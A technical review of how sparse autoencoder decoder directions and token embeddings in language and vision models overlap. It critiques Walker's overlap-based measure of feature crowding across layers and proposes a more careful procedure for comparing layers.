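### What remains after subtracting the mean

Biś and colleagues showed in 2021 that token vectors are nearly isotropic around their own centre, according to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026). Researchers had previously thought that the vectors occupied a narrow cone. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes Biś and colleagues' explanation, which is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in a consistent direction. The Stollenwerks' analysis explains why those pushes don't cancel.

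Subtracting the mean doesn't remove every effect of frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) cites Mu and Viswanath's finding that a few further high-variance directions also encode how common a word is. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* identifies a separate effect of the optimiser on rare tokens, which changes the model's predictions and remains after the subtraction. In the Stollenwerks' models trained with standard Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. Scaling the vectors to length one before subtracting the mean would therefore give different angles from scaling them afterwards.

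Near-isotropy around the centre is also a weaker condition than an even spread, because clustered vectors can be isotropic too if they form a tight frame. Ruling out clusters would require a measure sensitive to close pairs, such as ρ_mm.

### Output tokens and internal features

Output vectors differ in several ways from the internal feature directions that Walker's assumption concerns. They are readout vectors, which need not match the directions that earlier layers write. The tokeniser fixes their number before training starts, whereas training determines which internal features a model represents. Only one token comes next, so raising one token's probability lowers the total for the others, while many internal features can be active at once.

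The loss also acts directly on every output vector, but it affects an internal feature only through the layers that use it. The output vectors could therefore be evenly spread while the features of earlier layers are clustered, or the other way round. Walker found the most clustering in the middle layers, several steps of computation before the final scores.

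## Measurements on sparse autoencoder dictionaries

Researchers study a model's internal features by measuring the decoder directions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Studies of several language models and one vision model have found more overlap among these directions than among random ones. It is less clear whether the extra overlap comes from tight clusters or from directions crowding into part of the space, and how much of it amounts to interference.

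### Walker's measurements on Gemma 2 2B

Gemma Scope suits comparisons between layers because Lieberum and colleagues trained its SAEs with a common recipe. They trained every SAE with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens of text at the same learning rate. They also rescaled each layer's activations to the same average squared length during training, since the raw lengths can differ by orders of magnitude. For each layer, they released several SAEs that differ in L0, the average number of latents active per token. Walker doesn't say in *Feature Geometry* which L0 he chose.

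He used SAEs for the 26 layers of the pretrained Gemma 2 2B. For each SAE, he multiplied the decoder matrix by its transpose to get the cosines of all 134 million pairs of directions, and he did the same for 16,384 random directions. Since almost all the cosines are close to zero, he looked only at pairs with cosines beyond ±0.1. He plotted a histogram of these for every fifth layer, and then plotted their share of all pairs.

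The SAE directions had heavier tails than the random ones at every layer Walker showed. The first and last layers were relatively even, and the tails grew towards the middle of the network. He published plots without a table of values, but for comparison, a random set of this size has about 200 pairs beyond ±0.1.

Walker took the heavy tails as a sign that the directions are clustered. Heavy tails can also arise without clusters if the directions occupy only some of the dimensions. The table gives the values for random directions that occupy only part of the 2,304-dimensional space.

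| Dimensions used | Typical overlap (root mean square) | Pairs beyond ±0.1, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2,304 | 0.021 | 1.5 |
| 1,728 | 0.024 | 31 |
| 1,152 | 0.029 | 670 |
| 576 | 0.042 | 16,000 |

Using half of the dimensions raises the typical overlap by only 41%, but it makes the share of pairs with overlaps beyond ±0.1 more than 400 times as large. This share is therefore very sensitive to departures from randomness but a poor guide to their kind. It also includes pairs with strongly negative overlaps, whose directions are as far apart as possible.

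Walker tentatively suggested that features overlap in the middle layers because the model is probably combining lower-level features there into representations from which later layers can extract higher-level ones. Such combinations could produce large overlaps, since a combined feature that points halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. But Walker did not test whether the overlapping directions in the middle layers are related in this way, and he called for a more thorough investigation. The SAE itself might also produce such overlaps, since Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of features.

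### Instruction tuning in Gemma 2 9B

Walker's first challenge was that fine-tuning might skew directions that pretraining had spread out. His Gemma 2 2B result shows that fine-tuning isn't needed to produce an uneven dictionary, because he measured the pretrained model. To look for an effect of fine-tuning, he used Gemma 2 9B, for which Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

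These paired SAEs exist for layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42, counting from zero. They again have 16,384 latents, but in 3,584 dimensions. A random set of that size usually has no pair with a cosine similarity beyond ±0.1, so almost all the pairs in the tails reflect some structure. Instruction tuning made the directions slightly less even at layers 9 and 31, as Walker had predicted, but significantly more even at layer 20.

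The challenge therefore holds only in part. Instruction tuning may well change how the directions are spread, but it doesn't consistently make them less even, and the largest change Walker found made them more even. His "early" and "late" layers are about a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network, so they can't show what tuning does near either end, where the smaller model's directions were most even.

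Even the change at layer 20 may come from differences in SAE training rather than in the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained the SAEs for the tuned model separately, on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in the markers that frame a user's request and the model's reply. Each comparison thus involves two models and two SAE training runs on somewhat different text. Walker had no second SAE for the same model and layer, and so could not measure how much evenness varies between training runs.

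Lieberum and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on the pretrained model work well on the tuned one. When they replaced the tuned model's activations with reconstructions from these SAEs, its loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the tuned model. The two sets of SAEs differed more in reconstruction error. They speculate that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features and adds a few chat-specific ones with little influence on the next token. If so, most of the model's feature directions stay the same, and a large change in evenness would more likely reflect which features the new SAE picked out than a change in the model's own directions.

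### Eigenvalues and clustering entropy

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Yuxiao Li and colleagues at MIT examined the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They treated the decoder directions at one layer as a cloud of points and compared its shape with that of an isotropic Gaussian cloud.

They first calculated the eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix, which give its variance along each principal axis. If the directions used every dimension equally, the eigenvalues would be about the same. But even random directions give unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample. With 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is nearly five times the smallest, so a random cloud of the same size is a better baseline than equal eigenvalues.

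The k-th largest eigenvalue of the SAE clouds was approximately proportional to k raised to the power −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. At these exponents, the variance along a cloud's 100th axis is about 11% of the variance along its first at layer 12, and about a third at layers 0 and 24. For a random cloud it is about 90%. The SAE directions are therefore spread unevenly across dimensions at all three layers, and most unevenly in the middle. This could produce at least part of the heavy tails that Walker found there, even without tight clusters.

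The other measure, clustering entropy, looks for structure beyond unequal axes. Entropy describes how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and it falls when points gather in small regions. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Li and colleagues therefore define

clustering entropy = H_gauss − H,

where H is the entropy they estimate for the cloud and H_gauss is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. Stretching the cloud along one axis changes both terms equally, so the difference isolates clusters and other departures from a Gaussian shape. A higher value means more clustering.

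They describe the directions as strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers. However, the plot's caption says that clustering entropy is reduced in those layers, which by their definition would mean less clustering. The caption may be referring to H, which falls as clustering increases, but the wording is unclear. The clustering result is less reliable than the eigenvalue result, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbours are usually far apart.

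This layer profile agrees with Walker's, but the two studies are not independent evidence about the model because both use the Gemma Scope SAEs. Anything in the training of those SAEs that made the middle layers look uneven would affect both results. Their agreement does show that the profile doesn't depend on Walker's cut-off at 0.1. Li and colleagues report the pattern but don't claim to know its cause.

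### Dictionaries for other language models

An earlier measurement used an SAE that Neel Nanda trained on the neurons of a much smaller, one-layer language model for *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. A reader calculated the overlaps between the decoder directions of latents that fired on more than one token in 10,000. The overlaps had a variance of about 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions in the same space. The difference persisted when the reader left out latents that depended on only a few neurons.

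Nanda had also expected the directions to be almost orthogonal, but guessed that the numbers were too small to matter much. His guess is reasonable for angles, since the typical overlap rises from 0.022 for random directions to 0.045, which still leaves a typical pair within 3° of a right angle. But the mean squared overlap, which determines the interference error in the simplest case of a tied linear readout, is four times the random value.

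The reader also found a mean overlap of 0.0026, so a component shared equally by all the directions would explain less than 1% of the excess. Such a component is often responsible for the excess in output token vectors, but it can't be here. The cause can't be identified from the variance alone, because the variance would be the same if the directions were random but filled only a quarter of the dimensions, or if about 0.6% of the pairs overlapped by 0.5 and the rest were random. Nanda added that individual neurons are special directions in this kind of space, unlike the coordinates of a residual stream, so the result may not carry over to the layers Walker studied.

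*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and examined one neighbourhood of features in the residual stream at layer 15. The researchers started from a latent that responds to historical events harmful to humanity and collected 36 similar latents from three SAEs. Most of these concern wars, pandemics and other disasters. The least similar pair has a cosine of 0.28. By contrast, the largest cosine they found among about 32,000 random directions in the same 4,096 dimensions was 0.09, and among about 128,000 it was 0.10.

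This shows that some groups of related features lie far closer together than they would by chance. It doesn't show how common such groups are, since the researchers selected the latents for their closeness to one starting point. That selection also raises the overlaps within the group. For example, two directions that each have a cosine of 0.6 with a third, but are otherwise unrelated, have a cosine of 0.36 with each other. Some pairs also come from different SAEs and may be two estimates of the same feature. Several of the 36 latents are labeled "COVID-19", for instance. Overlap between such duplicates causes no interference in the model.

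Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses it to study the personas of Gemma 3 4B, and *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) uses it to trace errors in medical triage. Researchers could also use these dictionaries to test Walker's layer profile on another generation of models, but there are two complications. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so a random set of 16,384 directions has only about 50 pairs with cosine similarity beyond ±0.1, a quarter of the number for Gemma 2 2B. Also, the dictionaries with about 65,000 latents that *Many Are My Names* uses are available only at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 of 34, so they don't cover either end of the network.

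### Circles, lobes and families

Some clusters of SAE latents represent a single two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues consider a model that represents one property as a point in a plane, such as the position of a day in the week. An SAE could cover the plane with a few widely separated latents, but most points would then need two active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With many latents at closely spaced angles, a single latent can often approximate a point well enough. The SAE therefore tends to learn a group of overlapping directions for the one feature.

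To search for such features, Engels and colleagues linked every pair of decoder directions whose cosine exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They also tried a second clustering method. They then inspected the activations rebuilt from each cluster alone. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in order. The days and months also formed ordered circles in Mistral 7B.

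Features arranged in a circle can strongly affect Walker's measure. Seven directions equally spaced around a circle form 21 pairs, with cosines of 0.62, −0.22 or −0.90, so every pair lies beyond ±0.1. Ten such groups would contribute as many pairs beyond ±0.1 as chance produces in an entire dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2, the cluster of days was closer to a cone than a flat circle, because it also had an axis for the intensity of the representation. Directions on a cone share a component along its axis, so their cosines are higher. If each direction makes an angle of 45° with the axis, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.81, and the most distant ones have a cosine of 0.05 instead of −0.90.

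These overlaps don't necessarily indicate interference. Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis so that a feature can occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and only the subspaces of different features need to be nearly orthogonal. If they are right, a model could spread its subspaces as evenly as possible and still have SAE directions whose overlaps are heavy-tailed. The Apollo Research essay treats the order of the days as the interesting part of the finding, but that order doesn't affect most measures of evenness, since swapping two labels leaves the set of directions unchanged.

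Larger groups of features also share regions of the space. Li and colleagues passed 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which latents of a layer 12 SAE fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by this record alone, without using their directions, and called the groups lobes. One lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics. They then checked in two ways whether latents in the same lobe also point in similar directions:

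- They grouped the latents again by cosine and compared the two groupings. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels.
- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with more than 16,000 latents even a weak relationship can be highly significant. Li and colleagues also found that latents with higher cosines had more strongly correlated activity, though this was less pronounced at layer 0 than at layer 12. In a network with tied linear readouts, this arrangement would cause interference if the latents were active on the same tokens. The lobes show that related features lie near each other, but not how often they interfere, because two latents can fire in the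 same block of 256 tokens without ever being active on the same token.

At a finer scale, the researchers searched for groups of four SAE directions that form parallelograms, like the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and at first found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, they traced part of the problem to dimensions that encode irrelevant properties such as word length. Projecting out those dimensions made the parallelograms much clearer.

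*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes another type of group, found in SAEs trained on embeddings of more than 420,000 scientific abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as one vector. The groups, called "feature families", consist of a broad parent feature that is active on many abstracts and several more specific child features that are active on fewer. A parent and its child often need to be active on the same input, so overlap between their directions would cause interference more often than overlap between the directions for weekdays, which seldom apply to the same word.

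### A vision model

Clustering also occurs outside language models. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2-B, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images. Eight latents are active for each token, which usually represents a small patch of the image. The reconstructions account for more than 88% of the variance.

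Fel and colleagues compared the decoder directions with a random set and with an approximation to a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that minimizes the largest overlap. The learned directions had more large overlaps than either baseline and fewer close to zero. Their singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, also fell more steeply, so the directions were concentrated in part of the space. For a dictionary of this size, no arrangement can have a mean squared overlap more than 2.4% below the random value, so on that measure the learned directions could be much less even than random ones but only slightly more even.

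Some of the largest overlaps were negative, between almost opposite directions for contrasting properties such as white and black shirts. Latents in this SAE can't take negative values, so the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to reconstruct a property that can vary both ways. Such a pair counts as a large overlap, although its two latents need never be active together.

The clusters appear related to the tasks that the model's representations are useful for. Fel and colleagues picked out the 100 most important latents for each of three tasks: classifying images, dividing them into regions and estimating depth. The latents for one task overlapped with each other more than randomly chosen latents did. The selection explains part of this, because a latent scores as important if its direction aligns with the weights that a linear readout uses for the task, and directions that align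 with the same weights tend to align with one another.

The correlation between how often two latents fired together and how much their directions overlapped was only 0.28, so co-activation accounted for about 8% of the variance in overlap. This is consistent with the lobes in Gemma 2 2B, since a weak relationship can still be far beyond chance. But it is evidence against the idea that SAE directions overlap mainly because their features occur together, at least in this model.

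The comparison with random directions is hard to interpret because Fel and colleagues required every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, so that repeated runs would give similar dictionaries. If the activations lie mostly in one part of the space, the decoder directions have to lie there too, however the model's own features are arranged. Averages of randomly chosen activations would be a fairer baseline. Fel and colleagues also suggest a related cause, that minimising squared error leads an SAE to use more directions for the dimensions in which the activations vary most.

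### Which directions to count

Walker's measure weights every pair of decoder directions equally, but interference depends on how often features are active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can place a decoder direction correctly while the matching latent almost never fires, because the encoder alone determines which latents fire. He et al. consider it satisfactory if about 10% of latents never fire in 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 19% of all pairs include at least one inactive latent. The reader who analysed Nanda's SAE avoided this problem by leaving out rare latents, and still found more overlap than chance would produce.

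One could measure encoder directions instead, but *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that these mainly reflect the demands of sparsity rather than a latent's meaning. It treats the cosine between decoder directions as a direct measure of redundancy, meaning that two latents represent the same thing. He et al. found that latents with a high cosine tend to have similar interpretations, but they don't regard the cosine as a direct measure of similar meaning. The weekday latents support this caution, since Monday and Tuesday overlap heavily without being redundant. A heavy tail can therefore include duplicates of one feature, neighbouring parts of a multi-dimensional feature, and separate features that interfere.

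SAE training can also make a dictionary look more even than the model's features are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the decoder directions of one SAE stayed close to their random starting points while its loss levelled off early. That SAE used the same activation function as those in Gemma Scope, which also start from random directions. Some of the evenness Walker measured may therefore be left over from the start of training. The heavy tails must have developed during training, since random directions don't have them. Clusters can also form while directions stay close to their starting points. If a group of directions turn towards a common one, each can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point while every pair in the group reaches an overlap of about 0.36. But if the decoder directions for the first and last layers moved less during training than those for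 the middle layers, they would look more even for that reason alone.

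## Comparing layers and models by the spread of their features

Inferring from layer A's more even directions that it has less interference than layer B assumes that the SAEs are equally good at both layers and that less overlap means less interference. Either assumption can fail, because SAE training can add overlap that the model's features don't have or hide overlap that they do have, and overlapping features may cause little interference if they are rarely or only weakly active.

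### Overlap that an SAE adds

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE mix a general feature into more specific latents, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call absorption. *A is for Absorption* showed this with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on a quarter of the inputs, and each of the others on a twentieth. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The researchers then let feature 1 be active only when feature 0 was, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 1 now reconstructed both features, and the latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was active. The reconstruction remained perfect, and the SAE used one fewer active latent when both features were present.

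If a specific latent absorbs the general feature at full strength, its direction is (w₀ + w₁)/√2, where w₀ is the general feature's direction and w₁ is the specific feature's. This overlaps with w₀ by 0.71, although w₀ and w₁ are perpendicular. Two specific latents that absorb the same general feature overlap by 0.5. Twenty of them and the general latent form 210 pairs with overlaps beyond ±0.1, about as many as would be expected by chance in a dictionary of 16,384 directions for Gemma 2 2B.

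The case that Chanin and colleagues traced in a real model had much smaller overlaps. In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, the latent for "short" had a cosine of 0.12 with a linear probe (a simple trained classifier) for words that start with S. That is about a fifth of the main "starts with S" latent's cosine with the probe, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, which made up the difference. If the two latents share only the probe direction, they overlap by about 0.07. Absorption of this kind would fall below Walker's cut-off of 0.1 but still raise the mean squared overlap.

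Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. It showed no obvious pattern across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, so it doesn't readily explain the clustering Walker found in the middle layers. But the test covered only spelling, and it stopped working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information about the first letter to another token.

An SAE can also split one feature into several latents, whose overlap isn't interference between features. At layer 0, the same researchers found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. Splitting was more common at low L0 (few active latents per token). For a curved feature, such as the circle of weekdays, the number of large overlaps depends heavily on how many latents the SAE uses for it. Seventy evenly spaced directions on a circle give about 2,300 pairs with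 overlaps beyond ±0.1, compared with 21 for seven directions.

A dictionary with too few latents has a different fault, which is that its latents mix correlated features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, attribute this to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, the second of which was active only when the first was. The latent mostly followed the first feature but included the second at about a quarter of the strength, because this lowered the average error. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative component of the second.

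Suppose two latents track perpendicular features, and each also includes a third feature, which has no latent of its own, at a quarter strength. The two latents then overlap by 0.06, which is below Walker's cut-off, but the square of that overlap is eight times the mean squared overlap between random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with a copy trained for just as long without the added latents, and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. It varied little with the layer.

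Giving every layer a dictionary of the same size therefore doesn't make the SAEs equally good. If one layer represents more features than another, the same 16,384 latents cover a smaller share of its features, which makes hedging more likely. Enlarging both dictionaries reduces hedging but makes absorption more common.

### The wrong sparsity setting

The choice of L0 can also change the overlaps, even for the same model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active per input, so the correct L0 was 11, and an SAE with that L0 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct.

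The loss is lower for the mixtures when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true feature directions had 4.88. In a smaller test with five features, two of them active on average, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. Matching two SAEs on reconstruction error therefore doesn't ensure that either has found the right directions.

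Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose detecting the problem from the decoder itself. Their measure is the mean absolute overlap:

c_dec = average of |wᵢ · wⱼ| over all pairs of latents

For random directions, c_dec is about √(2/(πd)), or 0.0166 in 2,304 dimensions. In the network with 50 features, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on both layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three random seeds for each setting, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known property of the text, came just above that point.

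At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for one type of SAE. For SAEs with JumpReLU, the activation function that Gemma Scope uses, the minimum was nearer 250 to 300. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the absorption study include ones with L0s of 59 and 105, so some of these SAEs may well have an L0 that is too low. The researchers caution that c_dec sometimes has a broad minimum and matches probing results less well at high L0. They recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong settings.

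Walker interprets high overlap as a sign of crowded features in the model, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso interpret it as a sign of a poorly tuned SAE. We can't tell which explanation is right from the overlaps in one dictionary. Choosing the L0 with the lowest c_dec at every layer wouldn't help either, because it assumes that the true features are nearly orthogonal, which is part of what the comparison is meant to test.

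The right L0 may also differ between layers. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50–100 in layers 13 to 25. They warn against inferring an optimal L0 from this, since the results varied by letter. Still, if the number of active features changes with depth, SAEs with the same L0 at every layer will mix features more at some layers than others. Overlap could then appear to peak in the middle layers even if the network's features are equally spread at every layer.

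### Disagreement between runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations with different random initializations can learn different dictionaries (Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). The mean squared overlap might still be similar across runs, as it would be if each run found a different random sample of the same features, but researchers can only check this by repeating the training.

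Comparison with random directions can't replace these repeats. The mean squared overlap of 16,384 random directions varies so little that almost any difference between two trained dictionaries will look significant against it. The difference between two layers should instead be compared with the difference between two runs at the same layer. Agreement between runs wouldn't rule out faults that every run shares, such as absorption or a wrong L0.

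### SAEs with frozen random directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how much an SAE's scores depend on learned directions. The researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one control, they fixed every decoder direction at its random starting value and trained only the other parameters. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. The table gives averages over three seeds at an L0 of 160.

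| Decoder directions | Explained variance | Sparse probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed, drawn evenly from the sphere | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed, drawn using the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on sparse probing. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The nearly frozen SAE matched the trained one on this test. It scored 0.88 on a test of how well short descriptions predict when a latent fires, and the trained SAE scored 0.90.

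The paper's abstract somewhat overstates how well the baselines match trained SAEs, because it relies on the best baseline for each metric. Across all the models, layers and controls, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

The two fixed dictionaries matter most for Walker's method. One draws its directions evenly from the sphere. This is the random baseline, so it gets an excellent score for evenness, but it explains only half as much variance as the trained SAE. The other draws its directions using the activations' covariance. They are less even because they concentrate in the dimensions where the activations vary most, and the explained variance rises from 0.43 to 0.57. An SAE can therefore explain more variance by using uneven directions, without having found any of the model's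 features. If the activations at a middle layer vary mainly along fewer dimensions than those at the first layer, one would expect the middle layer's dictionary to be less even for this reason alone.

SAEs can also hide overlap by missing features. In the same study, the researchers generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with some features far more frequent than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In the small networks of Liu, Liu and Gore, the rare features were the crowded ones. If language models are similar, an SAE that finds mostly frequent features will make a layer's features look more evenly spread than they are.

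### A fixed cut-off at different widths

Some errors come from differences in model width rather than from the SAE. Cosine similarities between random directions fall outside Walker's cut-off of ±0.1 far less often in a wider space, so raw counts of pairs beyond the cut-off aren't comparable between models of different widths.

Dividing by the random count doesn't fix this problem, which is the same at every width. The table gives the expected counts for 16,384 random directions that use all the dimensions and for the same number confined to half of them.

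| Dimensions | Pairs beyond ±0.1, all dimensions used | Pairs beyond ±0.1, half used | Ratio | Mean squared overlap × d, half used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 740,000 | 6.7 million | 9 | 2 |
| 2,304 | 200 | 90,000 | 450 | 2 |
| 3,584 | 0.26 | 3,000 | 11,000 | 2 |

The raw count makes the widest dictionary with half its dimensions unused look 30 times more even than the one in 2,304 dimensions, while the ratio to chance makes it look about 25 times less even. Multiplying the mean squared overlap by d avoids both errors, since the result is 1 for random directions at any width and 2 for directions confined to half of the dimensions.

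A cut-off that shrinks with width, such as 4.8/√d, also works. It is 0.1 in 2,304 dimensions and 0.08 in 3,584. In both spaces, about 200 pairs exceed it by chance, and about 90,000 exceed it if half of the dimensions are unused.

Walker's comparisons don't have this problem, because both sides of each comparison had the same width. The problem would arise if someone compared his figures for Gemma 2 2B with those for Gemma 2 9B.

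### Overlap weighted by how features fire

Even with perfect SAEs, less overlap wouldn't always mean less interference, because the cost of an overlap depends on how the features fire. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference between latents i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = (wᵢ · wⱼ) E[aᵢaⱼ] = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ.

Here aᵢ is the strength of latent i, and E is the average over tokens. The first factor, ρᵢⱼ, is the overlap. The second, πᵢⱼ, is the share of tokens on which both latents are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Suppose one pair has an overlap of 0.6 and is active together on one token in a million, while another has an overlap of 0.05 and is active together on one token in 100. If Mᵢⱼ is 4 for both, the first pair has an effective interference of 0.0000024 and the second 0.002,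 more than 800 times as much.

The definition comes from the squared length of the reconstruction. Leaving out the decoder bias,

E‖ĥ‖² = Σᵢ E[aᵢ²] + 2 Σ_{i<j} Iᵢⱼ.

Each pair adds to the total if its overlap is positive and subtracts from it if its overlap is negative. Costa and Tolooshams call these cases constructive and destructive, but stress that neither term implies the interaction improves or harms the reconstruction. To compare SAEs, they add up the positive and negative parts separately and divide each sum by E‖ĥ‖². Comparisons between layers also need this normalisation, since activations differ in length across layers.

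They trained four types of SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with about 40 latents active per token. If all the latents are in use, an average pair is active together on only about six tokens in a million. In SAEs that used the same unit vectors for reading and writing, the total squared overlap rose during training while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. The directions therefore became less evenly spread as effective interference weakened, the opposite of what Walker's inference would suggest. They explain this by showing that a small training step tends to make the directions of two active latents more perpendicular. Training pushes apart latents that are active together, while others can move closer.

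When the encoder had its own directions, as in most SAEs, latents that were often or strongly active together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap. The positive and negative interactions then amounted to 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, with a net contribution of 15–25%. However, the encoder direction of one latent in such a pair was nearly perpendicular to the decoder direction of the other, so the SAE could detect the two separately even though it wrote them in similar directions. Decoder overlap alone would overstate how much these latents disturb each other's readings.

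Effective interference has a gap of its own. It is zero for two latents that are never active together, but an active feature can still cause a false reading of an absent one. A measure closer to interference as an error in reading is the average squared cross-talk:

Cᵢ = E[(Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) aⱼ)²]

This quantity counts every token, whether or not latent i is active, and allows for contributions that cancel each other. Summed over all latents, it is the error of a tied linear readout. A threshold in the readout would remove some of that error. For a readout with separate directions, the readout vector would replace the first wᵢ.

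Both measures also inherit the SAE's faults. In absorption, for example, the general latent is off whenever the specific one is active, so the pair's effective interference is zero even though the model's two features are active together. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that their measure changes with splitting and absorption and describes interactions between latents rather than between the true features.

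### Counting features by entropy

Layers can also differ in how many features they represent. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate this number from an SAE's activations. They first work out each latent's share of the total activation,

pᵢ = (total strength of latent i over all tokens) / (total strength of all latents),

and then the effective number of features,

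F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Latents that never fire don't count, which is an advantage over measures of the whole dictionary. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives ψ, the number of effective features per neuron. The researchers treat values of ψ above 1 as superposition.

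In small networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with a weight-based measure of superposition. In the language model Pythia-70M, the effective number of features peaked in the early MLP layers (the model's blocks of ordinary neurons) and then declined. The overlaps Walker measured peaked in the middle of the residual stream of a different model, so the two profiles are not evidence for or against each other.

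Adversarial training tended to raise F for simple tasks in networks with spare capacity, and to lower it for hard tasks or small networks. Elimadi's small networks, which represented fewer features after such training, show only the decrease.

F is better understood as a count of features weighted by use than as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, which is how Bereska and colleagues interpret it. Their interpretation is questionable because four features that vary independently need four dimensions to be mutually perpendicular, however unequal their shares are. F doesn't depend on the decoder directions, so two layers with the same F can have very different overlaps. F also can't exceed the number of latents in the dictionary, so 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions can't give a ψ above 7.1. Bereska and colleagues report that the estimate stabilizes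 as the dictionary grows if the sparsity penalty is suitable, so researchers comparing layers should check that it does so at each one.

### A procedure for comparing two layers

A comparison that deals with these problems could go as follows:

1. Train SAEs with the same dictionary size on the same text at several values of L0. Compare the layers once at equal L0 and once at equal reconstruction error, since one SAE per layer can rarely match both. Repeat with a larger dictionary to see whether the difference persists.
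2. For each layer, generate one set of random directions spread evenly over the sphere and another drawn from the covariance of that layer's activations. The second set shows how much unevenness the shape of the activations would produce without any learned features.
3. Train each SAE from at least three random starting points, and compare the difference between layers with the differences between runs.
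4. Remove latents that never fire. Report the mean squared overlap times d, which detects unused dimensions, and ρ_mm, the average of each direction's largest overlap, which detects tight clusters. If the layers differ in width, compare ρ_mm with its random value at each width.
5. Calculate the cross-talk and the effective interference from the latents' activity on real text, and report F alongside them.
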